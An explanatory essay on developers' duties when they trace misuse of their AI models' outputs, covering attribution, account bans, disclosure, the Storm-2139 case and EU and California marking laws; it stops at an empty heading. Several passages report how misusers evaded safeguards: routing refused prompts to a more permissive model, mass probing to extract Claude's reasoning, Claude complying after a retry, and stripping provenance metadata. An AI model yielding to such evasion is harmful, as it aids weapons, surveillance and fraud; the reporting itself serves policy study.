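# What AI developers owe when they recognise misuse of their own models' outputs

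## How a developer comes to recognise its own model's outputs

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer the public generative AI models, which produce text, images or audio. Most of what people make with them is harmless, but some of it later turns up as a fake photograph of a politician or a batch of comments from people who do not exist. Developers have become better at telling when such material came from their own model, and they can sometimes tell which customer's account produced it. A company that knows this has to decide whether it should tell anyone, help get the content removed, close the account or publish what it found. There is no settled answer, partly because "it came from our model" can mean that the company knows any of several quite different things.

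The debate involves providers, deployers and platforms. A provider is the company that offers the AI system. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses it, either by typing into a chatbot or by building a product on the model. A platform is the service where the content spreads, such as X, Facebook or Telegram. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that involved all three. OpenAI was the provider. The deployer was a network, very likely in Cambodia, that wrote advertisements with ChatGPT and used OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software calls a model) to run a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The platforms were the social media services that ran the advertisements and Telegram, where the conversations moved. OpenAI could read what the scammers typed into its models, but it could not verify how much money they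 took.

Much of the public evidence concerns influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes while hiding the identity and aims of the people behind them.

### Model, account and actor

Model attribution means establishing that a particular developer's model produced or processed a piece of content. Account attribution means establishing which customer account produced it, and actor attribution means establishing which person, group or state was behind that account. These are separate findings, and an investigator can establish one without being close to establishing the next.

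In January 2026, after US forces had seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, an image spread that showed him flanked by American forces. Many posts called it the first photo of him in custody. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, found uncropped versions and put them to Gemini, Google's AI model, which detected SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its tools. The check tied the picture to Google's tools but did not show who had made it. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates with publicly available material, traced it to an X user called Ian Weber, who had already claimed it in a post. *'Never expected this': Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward* (The Star, 2026) reports that Weber then told the news agency AFP he had used Google's Nano Banana Pro. Google may well hold records that would link the picture to an account, but those records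 are separate from the watermark, and Google would have to decide separately whether to search them. OpenAI says its own checks are similarly limited, because the signals it puts into content include no details of the user, the organisation or the prompt.

Model attribution also establishes less than people tend to assume. A real photograph can end up with a watermark if someone asks a model to retouch it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, cites Google's statement that the watermark cannot distinguish a wholly new image from an altered one. Asking Gemini about the image does not necessarily help. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tried this with an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini wrongly answered that Grimace had been added to a real photograph. False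 alarms may occur too. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged AI generation or editing in five images shared by politicians, although the people who posted them said AI had not been used.

It is just as hard to get from an account to the people behind it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both likely from China, that the company banned. The users in the cluster it named "Tech and Tariffs" wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and used vocabulary typical of China's public security system. One called their own social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI still could not establish which institution these users belonged to. It attributed the other cluster, "Data Center Bandwagon",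 to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments. OpenAI had the accounts and the prompts in both cases, so these are evidently not always enough to identify the institution behind an operation.

A developer that relies only on the name on an account may blame a customer whose credentials were stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals stole AI API keys, which let a customer's software use a model, from one of their targets. They then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

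### Starting from the account, and starting from the content

In account-led tracing, the developer starts with suspicious activity on an account and looks for matching published content. In content-led tracing, someone starts with published content and traces it back to the model and, if possible, the account.

OpenAI's February 2026 report gives a clear example of tracing outputs from known accounts. The company had found ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin with a large Telegram following. The main user generated batches of short English-language comments, and at least once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators searched for this material online and found six of the seven tweets on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar. They also found four comments from another batch on Telegram, posted by four accounts.

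One short comment could match by coincidence, but six matches from the same prompt are strong evidence that the text came from that ChatGPT account. They are much weaker evidence of who ran the six X accounts. OpenAI could not confirm how the text reached those accounts, and accounts in the wider group also seem to have posted material that its models did not write. The person who typed the prompt may have run all six accounts, or may have supplied the text to a client who did.

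The most-viewed of the six posts had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Because the same prompt had produced both, OpenAI could make a comparison that investigators rarely get. It concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text. Six posts are a small sample, and their wording differed, but the gap is so large that the conclusion seems reasonable.

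Account-led tracing can also find content that the developer's model never produced. In another case from the same report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Some weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI used details in the status report, including an unusual hashtag, to find posts that fitted the description but did not appear to have come from its models. A duty that covers only the outputs of a developer's own model would miss this case, although what OpenAI learned from it was arguably more valuable than most matches.

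Someone who has only a file may be able to trace it to a developer's tools but not to the person who used them. On 7 July 2026 an X account posted a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. For *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Payne (2026) ran the picture through OpenAI's public verification page. The page detected a SynthID watermark, which OpenAI now adds to its images as well. Payne could then report that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, but he could not tell from the result who had made it, and the account that posted it might have copied it from somewhere else.

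The check also did not give OpenAI a case to pursue. OpenAI says it processes such uploads only to look for its signals and does not store them unless the law requires it. This protects the person who uploads the file, but it also means that a developer can run a tool that recognises its outputs and not learn of any misuse unless somebody reports what the tool found.

Developers sometimes trace content back to accounts themselves. OpenAI's investigation of the Russian campaign it exposed in August 2026 began with AI-generated social media posts and ended with a ban on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI did not explain how its investigators got from the posts to the accounts. Developers also get outside help. A lead from Meta, which owns Facebook, prompted one of the investigations in OpenAI's February report, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and open sources alongside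 the company's own detection tools. Investigators often work in both directions on the same case, from accounts to content and from content to accounts.

How much an investigator can learn depends on the evidence available. Signed metadata is information attached to a file that records which tool made or changed it. The main standard is C2PA, whose metadata is also called Content Credentials. In a sample result that OpenAI gives to programmers, this metadata identifies the issuing company, the model and the time of generation to the second, but taking a screenshot can remove it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. A detector with the right key can find it, and it may survive changes that remove metadata. An investigator who finds neither can conclude little, and OpenAI declines to draw a firm conclusion when its checker finds nothing.

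The developer holds the rest of the evidence. It may log outputs in full or fingerprint them, which means keeping a compact descriptor of each one for later comparison. Account records, which include the customer's sign-up details and patterns of use, can be revealing when combined with outside reports. For example, OpenAI (2025) banned a cluster of accounts and noted that the email address behind at least one of them had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Current metadata and watermarks let an outsider trace an output to the model. To identify the account, the developer has to consult its own records, though a generation time in the metadata could narrow the search.

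Public signals are of very little use for short texts. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the European Union, offers watermarking as an option to API customers elsewhere, and restricts the detector to approved research and academic bodies. It also warns that short passages usually contain too little text for reliable detection, which makes tweets especially hard to detect. OpenAI could match the Rybar comments because it had the generated text to compare them with, and a developer can do this only if it retains what its customers generate, at least for a while. This also means keeping the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, so user privacy is at issue even before anyone decides whether to pass a name to the police.

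### What a developer could owe

A developer that recognises its model's output somewhere harmful could owe any of four things. Disclosure means telling someone outside the company, such as the public, the people targeted, another company or, in grave cases, the police. Takedown cooperation means giving a platform what it needs to find and remove the content. Account enforcement means acting against the customer, usually with a ban. Transparency reporting means regularly publishing what the company found and did. This includes transparency reports in the narrow sense, which give counts of banned accounts, appeals and government requests for data, and threat-intelligence reports, which describe particular cases of misuse and who the developer thinks was responsible.

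The duties require different amounts of knowledge. To tell a newspaper that a picture carries its watermark, a developer only needs to attribute the picture to its model. To ban someone, it must identify the account but not the actor behind it, as OpenAI did with "Tech and Tariffs". To accuse a government publicly, it must identify the model, the account and the actor. A platform can take down a post for breaking its rules without knowing which model wrote it, and mostly needs the developer to tell it where to look. The harm from a mistake also varies. A wrong label can discredit a genuine photograph, while a wrong referral to the police can implicate someone who was only writing fiction.

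Developers currently decide largely for themselves how far to go in responding to misuse. Anthropic says it bans the accounts involved, works out who was behind them "where the evidence allows", and shares what it has learned "when relevant". The main dispute is whether that much discretion is acceptable.

One position is that developers should decide on enforcement and disclosure themselves, since they know their own systems and may notice an operation while it is "still being built", as Anthropic put it in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. A second is that the law should require developers to mark outputs, detect misuse and report it, so that the public does not have to rely on a company's goodwill. A third, concerned with privacy, is that developers should limit what they monitor and pass on, because the records that expose a propagandist also contain everyone else's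 conversations. The fourth puts the main duty on platforms, where the content reaches its audience and can be taken down.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how reliably a developer can identify its own output, how often it would accuse the wrong person, and whether outsiders can check its findings. People also disagree about whether the harm comes mainly from making the content or from spreading it. The Rybar tweets suggest that it comes from spreading, at least for one batch. Better evidence could narrow these disputes, but it would do less to settle how much scrutiny of ordinary users is justified to catch a few bad ones, or who has the standing to decide. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist who is also studying OpenAI's text watermark, told the Associated Press, in the story WDBO carried, that companies now have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without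 democratic oversight, which he called an uncomfortable position for them.

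## The case for leaving enforcement and disclosure to developers' judgement

The argument for current practice starts from the fact that a developer may see the drafts of a propaganda campaign or the code for a weapon. Social media companies usually find a campaign only after the posts are up, and governments, UN panels and outside investigators have mostly learned about weapons programmes by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. A September 2026 report from Anthropic describes six weapons-related cases that the company found on its own service, including a group in northern Yemen that used Anthropic's model Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic loses sight of an influence operation once the content leaves Claude, but the stage it does see is probably the easiest one at which to stop an operation.

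Leaving enforcement to developers also lets them act quickly. One attacker in the same report went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If a developer needed a regulator's approval before closing an account, an attack like this would be over before the regulator had read the application.

Developers also want to protect their detection methods, because the people they are trying to catch study those methods. The operators of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude wrote an automated test to check that prompts Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. An AI lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. A rule that forced Anthropic to explain how it had caught these users would help them avoid detection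 next time.

The case for developers' judgement is most persuasive when it is unclear whether anyone has done anything wrong. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for harm as well as good, such as a project on venoms that could have led to painkillers or to paralysing agents. If developers had to file a report whenever a sensitive subject came up, they would mostly report scientists doing their jobs. Anthropic published five of its biology cases without naming the researchers' institutions or countries. It said that it was not claiming the researchers meant harm, and that naming them could expose them to harm.

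Developers can use their own judgement and still accept a duty to disclose misuse, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Anthropic says "we believe we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives a more practical reason. People who misuse AI tend to combine it with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with a second company's model, so each company sees only part of what they do. OpenAI publishes its cases so that other companies and wider society can better spot the rest. Both companies still decide what the duty requires. Anthropic, for example, chose its September cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and says they are not typical.

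### How an investigation runs

Anthropic publishes the steps its investigators follow. They detect suspicious activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone if they can, disrupt it, use what they learned to strengthen the company's safeguards and, finally, share the findings. One of the biology cases went through nearly all of these steps.

In May 2026, a classifier, an automated filter that screens for dangerous requests, blocked someone who wanted help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. The filter had worked, and Anthropic could have taken no further action. But the application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute, and this combination worried the company enough to open an investigation.

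The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide where it came from, and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of conversations. But the operators also used Claude outside that arrangement to help build the platform, and in doing so referred to academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. The investigators traced the platform through its operators' accounts and did not need to recognise any published output.

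Attribution is often the weakest step, and Anthropic attaches levels of confidence to its conclusions. It judged with only low confidence that someone who used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. It could not tie another user, who was working on a system to intercept torpedoes, to any specific organisation, but it still banned the account because breaking its rules was sufficient grounds.

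To disrupt the chikungunya platform, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that had carried the traffic. In its section on weapons, the company defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the actor, which it says shut down the whole operation. That claim can be true at most of the work done on Claude, because a ban cannot stop a project from continuing with other tools.

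Investigations have good reason to stay inside the company, because the company can use the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic uses what it finds to train its models and to build new detection tools, such as its recent classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Some of the findings are embarrassing failures by its own model. In one surveillance case, Claude correctly refused a request from a user linked to Chinese security services, then gave way when the user tried again. In a related case, it complied across many sessions. A regulator could order Anthropic to ban those users, but only Anthropic can change how Claude responds when other users make similar requests.

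### What a ban does and does not achieve

A banned user may open another account. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. At that point, the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic says it is banning further accounts as it detects them.

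Organisations with money can prepare for bans in advance. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of large-scale illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting a model's answers to train a rival model. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools of fraudulent accounts, which contained nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Individuals do the same on a smaller scale. A man running a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

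An account also does not always correspond to one user. Anthropic found that the account behind a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning the reseller cuts off all of them, including any who did nothing wrong beyond buying access through it.

A ban also cannot take back what the model has already produced. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards and runs on local computers with local AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban interrupted the consultant's design work but had no effect on the finished system. The Yemeni group had also built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

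The China-based operators of more than 20 dating apps had Claude play the people their customers thought they were meeting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The deception needed a model to write each new reply, so losing access should have disrupted the operation immediately, at least until the operators found a replacement. Bans seem to work best when an operation needs the model to keep running, and much less well when someone has already used the model to build a tool that works without it.

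Bans may still be worthwhile against people who come back. A new account requires a new identity and often a new means of payment, and returning users give investigators more evidence. Anthropic learned more about the chikungunya platform after the first round of bans than before it, including that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. It now tries to recognise returning users by their behaviour. For the most capable biology models, it wants to verify users' identities before giving them access. That would be harder to evade than a ban, but everyone else who wanted access would also have to prove their identity.

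### GTG-50014 and the customer who did nothing wrong

All of this assumes that the customer and the abuser are the same person. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. As mentioned earlier, these criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain and a nonprofit. At least one of them also used the stolen access to keep working on a website that sold stolen payment-card records.

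Anthropic says that its own systems were not breached and that every key came from a customer's environment. It says thieves can sell stolen keys, run attacks at the owner's expense, and gain "cover", because the activity appears to come from the owner. In the terms used earlier, account attribution is correct in such a case, since the records show which customer's key made the requests, but actor attribution is wrong, since that customer is one of the victims.

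A developer that acted on those records alone could do damage. If it banned the customer, it might shut down a business that depended on the model, and the criminals would move on to another stolen key. If it named the customer in a referral to law enforcement, the police would start with the wrong suspect. The customer needs to be told about the theft and given a new key. Signs of theft can be hard to see, though. In a separate case, a hacktivist ran attacks for a month by rotating between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

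Supporters of discretion can fairly cite this case to show why someone has to look at the facts before acting. It gives less support to their claim about speed, because a developer that can act within hours of noticing a problem may still take a long time to notice it. Anthropic says that it banned accounts associated with the group and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims, but it does not say how far into the three weeks it noticed the stolen key.

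### How findings reach other companies, authorities and victims

Other developers are the most obvious recipients of disclosures. The dating-app operators used Claude for conversation, another company's image model for profile pictures and a third, smaller model to suggest replies for the real people they had hired. Anthropic passed the relevant details to the providers. It also told Apple and Google which publisher identities the operators used in their app stores and how they had got past review. Its public report leaves out the publisher identities but describes how the apps evaded review and lists web domains, app names and similar indicators that other defenders could use. Anthropic also receives information from other developers. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offending on OpenAI's service led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was mass-producing political posts.

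Anthropic has told government agencies about some cases, including the chikungunya platform and a user linked to Iran who was compiling material to help target US naval forces. It is harder to decide when a developer should report an individual user to the police, and that question has its own evidence. Anthropic's accounts mention victims less often, and mainly when someone has broken into the victims' systems.

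Most of this sharing appears to be informal. Anthropic typically writes that it shared information with "industry partners" or "authorities" where appropriate, and rarely names a channel or a rule for what it had to share. Cybersecurity has more settled arrangements. In many industries, companies share warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes working with the healthcare centre, Health-ISAC, against RaccoonO365, a service that sold phishing kits and had added an AI-powered product. For sexual images of children, companies in the United States report to one body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Slides hosted by NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, list abusive images and prompts among the material that Microsoft reported to the centre after a case it calls Storm-2139.

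### Storm-2139 and enforcement through the courts

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that made abusive images with stolen access to its AI services. In late July 2024 the company noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited images on Azure OpenAI Service, its hosted version of OpenAI's models. Microsoft says its incident team cancelled the first stolen key and soon found more on an anonymous message board. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the network built software that let other people use stolen keys, and that the network and these users made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

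Banning the accounts would have punished the victims, so Microsoft replaced the keys. According to the NCSL slides, there were 379 keys, and Microsoft notified the customers. Microsoft's complaint says the misuse of those credentials would otherwise have continued past September 2024.

In December 2024 Microsoft then sued ten unidentified defendants in federal court in Virginia. A judge authorised it to seize a website that the network relied on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Once the filings became public, members of the network speculated about who the defendants were and began to blame each other, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers with tips about their associates, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. By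 February 2025 Microsoft could name four defendants, whom it placed in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft found the abuse through the use of the keys, and traceable outputs then helped with the investigation. Microsoft also had prompts to examine, and Azure OpenAI Service normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The images carried C2PA metadata that identified Microsoft's service, which Microsoft says helped investigators establish where many of them had come from. This model attribution did not identify who had typed the prompts. The network's software could also replace the metadata with its own, so the method could only work on images that still had the original.

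Microsoft also used the metadata in the lawsuit itself. Because the metadata contained its trademark, Microsoft argued that the defendants were distributing abusive images under its name and that people might think it had approved them. Law360 lists the case as a trademark suit. The argument is slightly odd, since the metadata was accurate and Microsoft's service really had made the images. But it suggests that a company that labels its outputs has its own reason to pursue people who misuse them, since its name is on the result.

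It is less clear how much the lawsuit achieved. Microsoft called it a powerful deterrent and cited the infighting as evidence, but had warned in its own complaint that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained more stolen keys. In a later summary, on a page that runs to June 2026, Microsoft says that the action cut off the network's revenue but mentions no arrests or judgment. The same page lists arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt that followed other Microsoft operations. The seizure and the naming of defendants still go well beyond what a ban can do. They also took months of work by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and outside lawyers, which few smaller developers could afford.

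### Uneven decisions that nobody reviews

Critics of this system can point out that its results depend on which company is involved. The chikungunya platform exploited this by sending a competitor the prompts that Claude refused. Companies also differ in how they treat customers. According to its complaint, Microsoft emails Azure OpenAI customers when it confirms abuse and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends them, except in severe or repeated cases. The cases in Anthropic's report generally end in a ban. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic was describing its most serious cases and many of Microsoft's customers are businesses whose own users may be at fault. Still, a customer's chance to answer an accusation should not depend on which model they chose.

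Disclosure is uneven even within one company. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions in its biology cases, where the potential harm was greatest, but named Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese AI labs in its account of illicit distillation. Both decisions can be defended, since Anthropic had given a humane reason for protecting the scientists and had high confidence in its attributions to the labs. But the labs are also its competitors, and it accused them of copying its product. Nobody outside the company had to approve either decision. Anthropic also notes that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The public therefore learned of one of the most serious kinds of misuse only when a company decided to disclose it.

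The companies defend their discretion partly on grounds of competence. Anthropic argues that a classifier cannot reliably tell a user's intent in highly technical fields, so a sound decision also needs information about the account and the institution behind it, which the developer is best placed to gather. It adds that early warnings give governments time to act and, in the most extreme cases, allow the police to step in. Anthropic can also point to its own candour, since its report describes Claude helping people it should have refused. These are good reasons to think that developers often decide well, but they do not explain who would put things right when a developer decides badly, or when it finds something serious and says nothing. Outsiders also have few ways to check what the companies choose to publish.

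In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft could cancel keys on its own authority, but it had to persuade a judge before it could seize a website, and the people it accuses can contest its claims in court. The company also does not want to rely on its own powers alone, and has published recommendations to US policymakers for modernising the criminal law on abusive AI-generated content. Requiring a judge's approval before every ban would be far too slow for the attacks Anthropic describes, but bans could be reviewed afterwards without that problem.

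The case for discretion is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Deciding whether a virologist's grant application is sinister takes expertise and context, and a fixed rule would do it badly. Once a developer has established that someone stole a customer's key, telling the customer takes much less judgement, and a law requiring it would still leave developers free to decide the hard cases.

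## The case for legal duties to mark, detect and report

Lawmakers in Europe and California have started with whether people outside a company can tell that a picture or recording came from its model. They argue that this should not depend on the company's goodwill, but they have mostly left developers to decide when to close an account or whom to warn.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for state legislators, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), describes the harms the legislators had in mind. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread of a leading candidate seeming to boast of rigging the vote. A multinational company's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake. At a California middle school, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated among their classmates. A reliable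 way to check the material's origin might have helped in the first two cases. It would have done less for the students, because a fake nude image humiliates its subject even when everyone knows it is fake.

Companies could have offered such checks without a law, and some did, but unevenly. OpenAI evidently had a workable way to watermark ChatGPT's text, but uses it by default only in the European Union, where the law now requires it.

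Voluntary marking also has a coordination problem. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's law, warned in the same analysis that developers might mark content in ways that large platforms cannot read, so users would never see the information. A law can push all companies towards the same standards, which one company cannot do alone.

Legislators were not quick either. California passed its first marking law, SB 942, in 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026, almost three years after the Slovak recording. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, quoted him as saying that the aim was to inform people better and leave the judgement about whom to believe to them. The law gives people a fairly weak right to check. Only the attorney general and other public officials can enforce it, according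 to *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A Californian who finds that a company's detector does not work can complain but cannot sue under the Act.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to make sure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust against alteration and compatible with other providers' tools, but only as far as current technology allows, and with allowances for cost and the type of content.

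The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the article. A provider must both mark its content and give the people who may come across it a way to detect the mark, so a watermark that only the company can read does not comply. The Act says that people must get the information by the time they are first exposed to the content, which the Commission takes to mean the moment when someone who wants to verify the content opens the detector. Someone who scrolls past a fake picture without suspecting anything therefore gets no benefit.

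Article 50(4) is meant for that situation. It requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. But it exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and the Commission's examples of such people include individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. In those cases, the provider's hidden mark may be the only one the Act requires, because providers must mark files whoever the user is.

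The marking duty also misses much of the misuse that developers have reported. It does not apply to source code, so it would not cover the rocket guidance software that the group in Yemen wrote with Claude. Standard editing, such as spelling correction, is also exempt. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that the final guidelines added translation to this exemption, although summaries and substantial rewrites still need a mark. A propagandist could presumably write posts in Russian and have a model translate them into fluent English, and the provider would have no duty to mark the translation.

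### How the Code of Practice turns the article into measures

Article 50(2) does not specify which techniques a provider should use. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, provides that detail.

Signatories must normally mark content in two ways, because no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. They attach digitally signed metadata recording that AI generated or altered the content, with a time stamp where possible. They also embed an imperceptible watermark, which may remain if the metadata is lost.

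Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, whereas text in a PDF or Word file needs both. The Code exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). A single tweet, such as one of the Rybar tweets, usually falls well below this limit. Seven tweets from one prompt might exceed it together, in which case the provider would have to watermark the batch. But once they appeared separately on X, a detector would have very little text to examine in each.

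Signatories must also make their best efforts to preserve marks. If a user uploads a file with recognisable metadata, the provider should keep that metadata intact as far as technically feasible. The provider's terms must forbid customers from deliberately removing or tampering with the metadata, and signatories may not promote tools meant to circumvent the marks.

Some of the information most useful to an investigator is optional. The Code encourages providers to include their company name, the name of the AI system and the time of generation in the metadata, and allows them to add the model version. Providers may also fingerprint or log their outputs, within privacy limits, but neither method can replace the required marks. They may also offer users a button that adds a visible label, which would help deployers meet their own duty under Article 50(4).

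#### Who can use the detectors

Each marking technique must have a matching detector, which must normally be free. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. No signatory may charge regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations, however many files they check. The same applies to trusted flaggers, which are organisations that EU countries recognise as reliable reporters of illegal content.

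Text detectors have different rules, because watermarks in free-form text are less reliable and a doubtful result could mislead people. A signatory may keep such a detector from the general public until the technology improves, but it must give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, again including police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. OpenAI has signed this part of the Code, but it limits access to approved research and academic bodies, a group that looks narrower than the Code's list. A fact-checker it turned away would have good grounds to object.

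Detectors must show users, where feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can ask for a signed copy of the result, with the time and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. A newspaper could keep this as proof of what the detector found. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. If the company closes down or withdraws its detector without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities. A company that offers a detector voluntarily can switch it off without handing it over.

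#### Quality and interoperability

The Code requires signatories to measure the error rates of their marks and detectors and keep them low, but it sets no maximum. Signatories test them against ordinary changes such as cropping, compression, paraphrasing and translation, and against deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark. Until common benchmarks exist, companies may use their own tests, which the authorities can review. A company's signature therefore doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, and how often detectors make mistakes has to be judged from other evidence.

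The Code's interoperability requirement is more concrete. Someone with a suspicious picture may currently have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a solution that reduces this work. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, join a shared detector or use a comparable solution. This is probably the most useful measure in the Code for people who don't know where a picture came from.

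### Dates, fines and signatories

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, so that duty has only just begun to apply to many existing products. Providers do not have to mark content they generated before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker, but it is too early to know how strictly national authorities will enforce the rules.

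By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories for the part of the Code that covers providers, and 266 in all. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, or Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council have signed the provider part, but one large image generator that stays out matters more than dozens of organisations like these. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 50(2) and show the authorities that their own measures are adequate, and the Commission has indicated that they can expect closer scrutiny. Authorities can still investigate whether signatories do what they promised.

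### California's law after SB 1000

AB 853, passed in 2025, postponed California's SB 942 and added duties for platforms, sites that host AI systems, and makers of cameras and recorders. SB 1000 then rewrote much of the law on 30 September 2026, within two months of its taking effect, and the changes applied immediately (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

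Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure must give, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The European Code requires less, since it leaves the provider's name optional. The identifier does not name the user, but a provider that stored it with its account records could presumably use it to find the account. The disclosure duty itself does not require the provider to keep such a record.

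Unlike the European rule, California's does not cover text, so a Californian who suspects a chatbot wrote a batch of political comments has no right under that law to check them.

SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now covers any generative system publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions. Providers must offer a free verification tool, but can rely on one built by someone else. The tool does not have to flag content that a system only cropped, resized or recoloured. This should prevent some of the confusion when a real photograph passes through an AI editor.

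The most contested change removed a rule requiring providers to offer users a visible label. Becker argued that such labels lead people to assume that unlabelled content is genuine. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which welcomed much of the bill, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Becker's concern is reasonable, but people could draw the same false conclusion from a missing hidden mark once they get used to checking for one.

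The penalties are modest for a large company. In August, Morgan Lewis put them at $5,000 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. The state can also ask a court to order the company to comply, which may matter more. Other duties will follow, including one for large platforms to detect and display provenance information from January 2027. The state also now prohibits deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

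### China and India

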